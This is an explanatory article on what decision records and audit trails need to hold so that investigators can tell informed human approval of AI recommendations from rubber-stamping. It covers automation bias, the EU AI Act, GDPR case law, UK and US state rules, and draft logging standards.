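# Audit trails for human-AI decisions: what to record so that investigators can tell informed approval from a rubber stamp

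## Human approval of AI recommendations and the record it leaves

In a hybrid decision, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person, called the reviewer or approver, must approve, change or reject it. For example, a credit officer signs off a loan memo that a language model drafted, or a hiring manager turns down applicants whom a screening tool scored low. Organisations use reviewers partly to catch the AI system's errors and partly to make someone accountable for the result.

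When a hybrid decision goes wrong, investigators have to find out whether the reviewer knew enough to decide or only pressed a button. Reviewers' memories are unreliable, particularly if they approved two hundred cases that week, so investigators rely heavily on what the organisation stored. The decision record is everything the organisation stored about one hybrid decision, from the model's input to the reviewer's final act. It includes the display record, which preserves what the reviewer's screen showed, what it left out, and what it showed only after a click. An audit trail is the ordered, protected collection of decision records that an outsider can inspect later.

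In this section, consent means the approver's consent to the AI's recommendation. Separate laws govern a patient's consent to treatment and an applicant's consent to the processing of her data.

### One decision, step by step

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, examined in 2026 how employers use automated recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green and gives the recruiting manager each applicant's rating and answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but gives priority to the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the reds before clicking a button to reject them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that the law therefore treats them as solely automated decisions.

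In an invented example, a model assesses a red applicant's written answers using weights that the recruiter chose for qualities such as adaptability, and gives her a fit score of 31 out of 100. Some systems add a confidence score, which is easily confused with the fit score but estimates how likely the output is to be right. A confidence score of 0.6 would mean, at face value, that about four in ten such outputs are wrong. The manager could rely on that figure only if the tool had good calibration, meaning that its confidence scores closely matched the share of outputs that turned out right.

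Next the software builds the screen. It shows the 31 as a red badge, leaves out the confidence score and puts the answers behind a link. The manager clicks "reject". A second later, the system e-mails a refusal and takes the applicant off the list.

An ordinary application log covers these six steps very unevenly:

| Step | What the log usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The answers and their time of arrival | Which parts the model actually processed |
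| Model output | The final score | The model version and the weights in force that day |
| Confidence score | Sometimes the number | Whether the number reached the screen |
| Screen | At most, the fact that a page loaded | The red badge, the hidden answers, the order of the list |
| Human act | A user name, a time, the word "rejected" | What the manager opened, read or considered |
| Effect | The fact that an e-mail went out | A link between that e-mail and what the manager approved |

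Audit trails hold less detail about the point where a person and an AI system interact. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require event logs for high-risk systems, and *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability in applications built on large language models, rates the maturity of event logging as high. It gives a lower rating, "emerging", to storing the model version, prompt, retrieved sources and uncertainty behind each output, and reports finding no standard format for doing so.

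The gap in the last row calls for approval binding, a technical link that ensures the system carries out exactly the action the reviewer saw and approved. A mismatch is unlikely in recruitment but is a serious worry with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Loring and Baptista (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, point out in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that a person who approves an agent's objective at the start may not have approved the tools it then uses, the messages it sends or the records it alters.

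### What makes an approval informed

An approval is informed when the person giving it weighed the material facts, with enough time and competence to do so and the power to refuse. A rubber stamp is an approval given without assessing the case in a way that could have led to a refusal. Either kind of approval can be given to a correct or an incorrect recommendation.

Some approvals are neither informed nor rubber stamps. A reviewer may carefully study a screen that does not show the one fact that mattered. That reviewer assessed the case and might have refused, so the approval was not a rubber stamp, but it was uninformed.

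Most of these conditions have counterparts in philosophical work on responsibility. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person needs four things to do this: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to prevent the harm.

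**Material facts.** A fact is material if it could change the decision. Sterz and colleagues hold that the overseer must understand what the system is doing, which risks exist, how to intervene and what an intervention would bring about, but only well enough to reach the objective. Loring and Baptista think an interface that supplies only a result and an unexplained confidence score may not be enough for this. They say a reviewer may need, among other things, the underlying inputs, source materials and known limitations of the model. The condition is difficult to apply in the recruitment case. The manager could have opened the applicant's answers with one click, and it is debatable whether a person "has" a fact that the screen offers but does not display.

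A reviewer whose employer expects several hundred decisions by the end of the day can technically reject any recommendation, but Loring and Baptista regard that reviewer as working in a different control environment from a colleague who has time to disagree. Reviewers also need to be able to pay attention. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, that person lacks what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, though not because of a character flaw.

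As early as 2019, the ICO wanted reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and to weigh and interpret it instead of routinely applying it. Technical skill may not be enough, because some risks are visible only to someone who knows the social or cultural setting.

**Power to refuse.** Formal permission to refuse a recommendation is weak evidence of the power to refuse it. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or giving input that the workplace ignores by default. Taking choice away may also affect the other conditions. In an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves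 and the crash. These self-reports do not establish that the participants without a choice knew less, but they suggest caution about a reviewer's later statement that "I had no idea".

**Actual assessment.** The conditions so far describe what a person was able to do, and someone may meet them all and still approve a particular case without assessing it. Good intentions make this less likely, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that drew on workshops and theories of work design, proposes making the job more motivating. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. A training certificate doesn't show that an assessment took place. Chaturvedi and colleagues contrast "ceremonial" sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning.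 An experienced reviewer may do that in seconds on an easy case, so a fast approval is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the assessment.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Bainbridge (1983) raised the underlying concern in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about operators in process plants and on flight decks whose work had shrunk to watching automatic controls. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period.

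Reviewers have less reason to keep checking as the tool becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a day. If the tool errs once in 10 cases, the reviewer sees five errors a day and has good reason to keep checking. If it errs once in 1,000, the reviewer sees one error about every four working weeks, and the other 999 checks end in agreement. Reviewers then lose skill as well as the habit of checking because, as Bainbridge argued, the knowledge needed to handle unusual situations develops only through use and feedback.

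Bainbridge also saw a logical difficulty that diligence cannot remove. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the operator and the system disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She thought a human monitor could at most judge, at a higher level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Reviewers of AI recommendations are often better placed than her operators, since a hiring manager can read an applicant's answers and form an independent view. But they face the same difficulty when the model draws on more data than a person can take in.

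She noted that plants used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could likewise fill in a compulsory "reasons" box on an approval screen without thinking about the case. She also thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Organisations today sometimes place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch them. The purpose is different, but reviewers who met such errors often could lose trust in the system in a similar way.

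*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed a large body of experimental research. Earlier work had mostly treated complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated process, separately from automation bias in the use of decision aids. The review combined them in one model based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A complacent reviewer may therefore be overloaded as well as bored, because the employer has set a long queue and a reliable tool leaves few errors to find.

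Later experiments have measured these effects, and the results vary. Some people make the opposite mistake and overrule accurate outputs, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught the machine's errors. The override rate (the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject) is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 1% could come from an excellent tool with attentive reviewers or from a mediocre tool with reviewers who have stopped checking.

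### Policy, process and evidence

"A human reviews every output" can describe a rule, a working arrangement or a specific past event. Loring and Baptista distinguish the stated control (what a policy or contract promises), the operating control (the mechanism that carries out the promise) and the evidence that the mechanism operated. For human review, the mechanism includes the reviewer's training, information, time and authority, and protection from incentives that reward speed or assent. The evidence includes approvals, overrides and material showing what the reviewer considered. An entry that reads only "approved" may not show what information was available or whether anyone evaluated it.

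Each of the three can exist without the others. In the invented recruitment case, the policy was sound, since the training told the manager to review all the scores. The process made review possible, at least in theory, because the tool supplied the answers. But the manager still did not review the red candidates. The ICO found the same pattern among real employers. Most of those it dealt with believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. Conversely, a conscientious reviewer whose employer stored only the click cannot prove that the review took place.

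Financial auditors have dealt with the same problem for longer. Managers at large companies regularly review figures and sign to confirm that they have done so, and auditors then have to decide how much evidence the signature provides. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, said in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors should look at the reviewer's competence and authority, the information used, and the steps for finding and resolving significant differences. They also may not infer that a control is effective merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

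The comparison is limited because an auditor of a monthly or quarterly management review has few reviews to examine and can ask the manager about them, while a reviewer of AI outputs may approve thousands of cases in the same period and remember almost none. General evidence about the process also doesn't establish whether a particular approval was informed. As the ICO observed, one recruitment round can contain real human involvement for some applicants and none for others.

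### The investigator's four questions

An inquiry into one approval therefore has four things to establish.

1. What information did the system hold? This covers the input, the output, any confidence score, and the version of the model that produced them.
2. What did the screen show the reviewer? This includes the order and prominence of the items, and whatever lay behind a link.
3. What did the reviewer do? The final click counts, and so does everything before it: pages opened, sources consulted, questions put to a colleague.
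4. What could the reviewer have done instead? The answer depends on the buttons available, the reviewer's authority and workload, and the consequences of saying no.

The answers matter most in comparison with each other. Suppose the red applicant had described the experience the job required and the tool had missed it. If the screen gave the manager no way to reach her application answers, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. If they were one click away and the manager never opened them, the investigator looks first at the manager, then at how many applications the employer expected the manager to clear that day. If the manager read them and rejected her anyway, the investigator needs to know whether managers at that firm could move a red candidate forward, and how the firm had treated the last one who tried.

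## What laws and standards require a decision log to hold

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs of what a high-risk AI system does. Data protection and insurance laws require a person to take a real part in certain decisions, but mostly leave organisations to work out how to prove that this happened.

### Automatic logs under the AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. In recruitment, for example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

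Under Article 12, whose amended dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to any of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
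- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation.

The Act lists no required fields for most high-risk systems, so the maker of a recruitment tool has to decide which events are relevant. A sudden fall in accuracy clearly is relevant. It is less clear that the manager's click on "reject" counts, and harder to argue that the order in which the screen listed the applicants does. The stated aim is "traceability of the functioning" of the system. Recital 71, an explanatory passage that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* prints beside the article, ties traceability to how systems perform and whether they comply with the Act, but contains nothing about what a reviewer saw.

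The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Article 12(3) sets a minimum for these logs:

- the start and end of each use of the system, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
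- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item is the closest these articles come to requiring a record of human approval. It refers to Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must include the face the camera captured and name the database, but it need not include the photograph the verifiers compared with that face, the strength of the match, or their reasons for confirming the identification.

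The start and end times also don't show how long anyone looked at a match. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines operational use as the continuous period in which the system is active and performing identification. A camera that runs all day could therefore produce one pair of times, however long each verifier spent on each match.

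EU or national law may also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The log may then contain no verifiers' names, even though a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months is short compared with many disputes. If the rejected applicant finds out after eight months that the tool misread her answers, the employer may lawfully have deleted the log. Neither article adds to what the logs must record. Both cover logs that the system generates automatically, so notes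 that the manager typed into a separate personnel file probably fall outside them.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 12 that shows how much further a log could go, with sample records for three invented systems. The sample for a tool that helps decide promotions includes when each user reviewed a candidate's profile, the assessors' comments, and the justification for the final decision. The sample for a biometric attendance system includes the confidence level of each identification. The guide's general list of common fields also includes the model version, its configuration and the user's identity, but not what appeared on the user's screen.

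### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

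They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The term is unusual enough in a statute that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines its legal implications at length. On its face, the requirement concerns awareness, so a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough.

These duties all concern what a person is able to do, and each applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review a particular output before the deployer acts on it.

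The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for employers and other deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They may decide how to organise their own resources and activities for this. When police use a system that identifies people from recorded footage, they must also document each use in the police file, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of the system's output. The article doesn't specify what the file entry should contain.

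An informed approval depends partly on the reviewer's competence, and the law on competence has become somewhat looser. Since July 2026, the Act's general rule on AI literacy has required organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but it expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any individual's level. The stricter wording of Article 26 still matters for people who review high-risk outputs.

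### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

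The rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in 2026 could in principle stay outside Article 12 for as long as private employers use it unchanged. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. For Annex I products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law is protective enough to limit duties such as those in Articles 12 and 14.

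Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the delay means that the logs that could support the explanation are not compulsory until December 2027. A deployer might reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, which makes it uncertain how useful the right is in the meantime.

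Mahale also questions whether the logs, once compulsory, will be enough for AI agents. He built a four-step chain in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it. One method, which finds the last step with a measurable effect, identified the acting step in all 60 runs. Another, which estimates how much each step's own action changed the outcome, identified the retrieval step in 52. Both answers are defensible, and he argues that no record the Act requires would show which one a provider had given. This was a toy chain, not a deployed product, but a person who approved only the final action would have the same difficulty saying what they had approved.

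### Two draft standards for logging

Article 12 specifies few fields, so the detail will come largely from technical standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. As of 5 June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had entered public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the first deadline in the Act.

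The standards could appear sooner because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies behind the European text, decided as a temporary measure that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then be deferred to the next version. The first edition might therefore not require a display record, even if someone asked for one in the 2026 enquiry.

The definition of traceability under Article 12 in prEN 18229-1 requires logs to let an authority or the provider reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The purpose is to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without recording anything about the reviewer, except in remote biometric identification, where the draft has a separate clause on the people involved in review.

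Other parts of the draft are more promising. The provider must analyse hazards to choose which events to log. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which might take much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a manager's failure to open an application could be an event if the provider had identified unread applications as a hazard. However, the definition does not require the provider to identify that hazard.

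The international text was circulated for comment in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That draft is wider in scope, with separate triggers for logging in normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its examples of what a log may contain include a user's override as an event, a screenshot as a free-form entry, and a manual annotation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrotechnical association, lists what a log must contain: error details, the handling of errors, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. That list would help an engineer find a fault, but an investigator would learn from it who was logged in and little about what that person knew.

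Private formats can have equally weak requirements for recording reviewers. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for the work of AI coding agents. Each record must name an accountable owner, but the field for human reviewers is optional.

### Data protection law and real human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent. A decision can fall outside the article if a person takes part in making it, so the article's scope depends heavily on what counts as taking part.

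In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful and come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The authorities also told organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage, but that record covers the process rather than individual cases.

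SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank employee's involvement at the final step therefore did not settle whether the decision was automated, and a lender that wants to show its staff really decide would need to know how often they depart from the score.

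A second ruling, against the Austrian arm of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet in February 2025, gave people subject to automated decisions a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. To give one, a company would probably have to keep the output and the main inputs, but it would not need to know what any employee saw on screen.

The United Kingdom has since written the test into statute through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count. The ICO used this test when it found that the manager who glanced at red-rated applicants had rubber-stamped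 their rejections. Given that finding, the employer owed each applicant information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Such a finding does not always make the decision unlawful, because the Act permits many solely automated decisions.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A tool falls outside the rules if a person is involved in the decision, which means that the person must:

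- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act because it concerns what the person does, not only what the person could do. A recruiter who never opens the applicant's answers would probably fail it. But the rules do not prescribe a field-by-field record of the review. An employer that claims the exemption has good reason to keep evidence, but may decide what kind.

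Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to preserve data from automated decision systems for four years, including data that results from their use. A stored confidence score seems to qualify. The duty covers only records that the employer creates or receives, so it doesn't apply if the software discards the score before anyone stores it.

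### Clinicians who must decide insurance denials

Some US states reserve certain decisions for a qualified person. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity, and only after reviewing the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. State officials may inspect the software for audits.

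That law is in a part of the California code that already regulated denial letters. The insurer must give the clinical reasons for refusing treatment, and must tell the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The provider can therefore phone the person who made the decision, which no other text discussed here guarantees.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, a phrase broad enough to include software. Arizona's insurance code also requires the director to sign and explain written refusals of prior authorisation.

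Both states' statutes thus produce a written record of a named person and a set of reasons. But software can draft clinical reasons as easily as it drafts a recommendation, and neither statute requires the insurer to record whether the clinician opened the patient's file or how long they kept it open.

### Whether any text requires a display record

No provision discussed above expressly requires an organisation to preserve what the reviewer's screen showed. The 2025 ISO draft comes closest, but it mentions a screenshot only as an example.

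The AI Act can reasonably be read as implicitly requiring a record of what the reviewer's screen displayed. Article 14 requires the provider to use appropriate interface tools and enable the overseer to interpret the output correctly. A recruitment screen that hides the applicant's answers behind a link, or leaves out a warning, might breach it. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks. If a poor screen can lead reviewers into harmful decisions, what it displayed is such an event, and a provider that can't reconstruct the display will struggle to show that it complied with either article.

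The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published similar advice that an organisational chart does not prove oversight and that a deployer needs evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The list does not include a record of what the reviewer saw on screen.

A provider could reasonably answer the argument from Article 14 by saying that it can document the interface's design, keep a dated copy of each version and test the screens on typical users, all without storing what appeared in any single case. An investigator could then establish what the manager's screen was able to show in March, but not always what it did show, since the list may have been sorted differently that day or the answers may have failed to load. The definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 also favours the provider,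 because it is about how the system functioned. So Article 14 gives fairly good support for keeping old versions of the interface, and much weaker support for recording the display for every decision. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 12, 14 and 26, which could settle whether a display record is required.

In the table, "implied" marks a field that the text does not name but that an organisation would probably need in order to comply or to prove that a person was involved. The two standards are drafts and are not yet binding.

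| Text | Output | Confidence score | Screen shown | Reviewer's identity | Time taken | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12(1)–(2) | Implied | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 12(3), remote biometrics | Partly: input behind each match | No | No | Yes | No: only the period of system use | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | Arguable | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Only if already logged | Only if already logged | Only if already logged | Only if already logged | Only if already logged | Only if already logged |
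| prEN 18229-1 (2026 draft) | Depends on hazards | Depends on hazards | Not part of traceability as defined | Remote biometrics | Not part of traceability as defined | Not part of traceability as defined |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Depends on risk | Depends on risk | Screenshot as an example | User ID where privacy permits | Timestamps only | Annotation as an example |
| GDPR, Article 22 and case law | Implied | No | No | Implied | No | Implied |
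| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Implied | No | No | Implied | No | Implied |
| California rules on automated decisions | Implied | No | No | Implied | No | Implied |
| California employment rules | Yes, if created | Yes, if created | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 1120 and existing code | No | No | No | Yes, in the notice to the provider | No | Yes |
| Arizona HB 2175 and existing code | No | No | No | Yes, by signature | No | Yes |

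## What a record must contain to answer questions about human review

The laws and draft standards don't specify most of the fields in a record, so an organisation that wants to show that its approvals were informed has to choose them itself. It can start with the questions an investigator would ask and work out which facts would answer them.

### When a log can answer a factual question

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a test for whether investigators can answer a question from a log. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. It excludes questions about fairness and explainability, which require evaluation or concern a system's behaviour across many cases.

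To answer a question of this kind, a log must label events with their legally relevant category, which Janssen calls typing. An entry that reads "message sent" is not enough if the legal question is whether personal data went to an outside party. The log must also record the relation on which the answer depends, for example that the message drew on a confidential file, or that a permission was still valid when an agent used it. Without this information, two histories with different answers could leave identical logs, and nobody could tell from the log which answer is true.

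One of Janssen's examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" Janssen holds that the answer depends on whether a person had authority and a usable window for intervening at the decision point. Suppose a log shows only that an agent proposed a payment of €8,000 at 14:02:10 and that the bank's system sent it, marked "permitted", at 14:02:40. A supervisor with the power to stop the payment may have seen the proposal at once and had a working stop button for 30 seconds. Or she may have been able to stop only payments of up to €5,000, or the alert may have reached her at 14:02:39. The log is consistent with all three cases. To distinguish them, it also has to record who was entitled to stop this payment at that moment, when the proposal reached that person, and when it became too late to act.

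Even then, deciding whether a review window was long enough to be usable takes some judgment. Thirty seconds may be plenty for spotting a wrong account number but far too short for checking a supplier's contract.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a log can carry the right labels and relations and still be incomplete, selective or false. Janssen writes that the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness". For example, a bank could truthfully record that every officer may overrule the model, while its managers punish officers who do.

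The criterion could be called trivial, since investigators cannot use a log to answer a question about facts it does not hold. Janssen concedes that it would be trivial if organisations' existing logs had the labels and relations, and has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would receive the same cases, one with a plain action log, another with the log plus a map of what derived from what, and the third with a record containing both legal labels and relations. Panellists could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the full record on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report had no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited panellists.

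The criterion also has a limit for detecting rubber stamps, because no field can record whether a reviewer mentally weighed the case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be determined even when every record is available. A decision record can therefore rule out an informed approval more firmly than it can establish one. An approval was uninformed if the decisive fact never reached the reviewer by any route, but a record that the fact was on the screen for two minutes shows only that the approval may have been informed.

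### Existing designs for decision records

A 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures, on this view, come from breakdowns between the person and the system, for instance when nobody is sure who is deciding. The paper calls the missing material the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum schema to fill it. The schema has six elements, glossed here with everyday examples:

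- authority transitions, when control of the decision passes from the system to a person or back;
- the system's declared role and its observed role, which differ if an employer calls a tool advisory but its score settles every case;
- oversight checkpoints, when a person is supposed to check the work;
- repair episodes, when someone notices a mistake or misunderstanding and tries to put it right;
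- grounding signals, which are signs that the person and the system were working from the same information;
- final decision ownership, meaning who took the decision in the end.

Repair episodes, in which a reviewer questions the AI's output and it is corrected, are the most useful addition to a record for detecting rubber stamps. If a manager queried a score, received a corrected one and then approved it, the exchange is evidence that the manager thought about the decision, but an ordinary log would show only "approved".

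The schema has little support so far. The paper illustrates it with a made-up hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a passenger relied on wrong information from an airline's chatbot. No employee approved the chatbot's answer, so the case is better evidence for recording ownership than for recording checkpoints. The paper also presents its schema as an interpretation of Article 12 of the AI Act, but the draft European standard defines traceability by how the system functioned, which suggests a narrower reading.

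*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) approaches the problem from fraud detection, and most of its design concerns the machine. It groups the contents of a decision record under six properties: the context, the logic, the links to other systems, indicators of quality, any human override, and the timing. Solozobov rates a conventional machine-learning system with a human reviewer as producing only one of the six, the logic, without extra instruments, and says that such data cannot separate a substantive override from a ceremonial one.

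*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion paper, specifies the detailed fields but requires little information about approvals, a serious weakness for investigators trying to identify rubber stamps. If a reviewer overrides the model, the record must include the original output, the new one, the reviewer's identity and the reasons. If the reviewer approves the output, the only compulsory entry about human judgement is "false" under "override occurred". An organisation may instead classify the case as a human decision, which makes a name and reasons compulsory, but the schema does not force it to. The schema also gives a busy reviewer a small reason to agree, because only disagreement has to be explained.

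Kainan and Hershman's format for AI coding agents, Agentic Process Evidence, also records who reviewed a change but not how they reviewed it. Its session log can hold every prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and each tool call with its arguments and results. In their worked example, three sessions between 08:51 and 09:10 produce one change to a program. The entry for the human reviewer is an e-mail address, which is also the owner's, and nothing shows when she opened the change or which parts of it she looked at. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, requires logs to include the operator's identity, the input reference, the output and risk flags, but not what the operator saw.

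### The fields, one by one

A record that could support a finding about human review would begin with an input snapshot, a copy of what the model received at the time. A link to the customer's file is a poor substitute because the file may change later. The snapshot should also identify anything the system received but failed to process. If the system retrieved documents to support its answer, the record should include the exact versions. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) goes further, proposing a system, not yet built, that would log every update to its medical library so that an auditor could see what guidance was available on the day of a recommendation.

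The record should also identify the versions of the model, the instructions given to it, the business rules and the screen software. Solozobov gives the example of a transaction that scores 0.72 for fraud risk and passes because only scores of 0.75 or more go to review. Anyone asking later why it passed needs the threshold and the rule as well as the score. The record should also include the full output, with its wording, explanation and any confidence score.

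The display record should show the order and prominence of the items, which content was hidden until the reviewer clicked, and which button the software had already selected. Software can list the facts that the screen left out by comparing the stored input and output with the contents of the page. The record should also include failures, such as an attachment that did not load, because they change what the reviewer sees.

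The reviewer's entry should give the role and authority the reviewer held at the time, as in Janssen's example. A job title is too vague, so the entry should record whether the reviewer could refuse this case alone and up to what amount, what training they had received, and how many other cases were waiting that day.

Few of the designs above record the reviewer's own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. To collect it, the software shows the case without the recommendation, asks for a provisional view, and only then reveals the output. An investigator can then compare the provisional view with the final decision and, if they differ, ask what changed the reviewer's mind. If they match, the reviewer at least did not simply copy the recommendation, though they may have entered the first view carelessly. The extra step takes time on every case, so an organisation might reserve it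 for the most consequential decisions and a random sample of the others.

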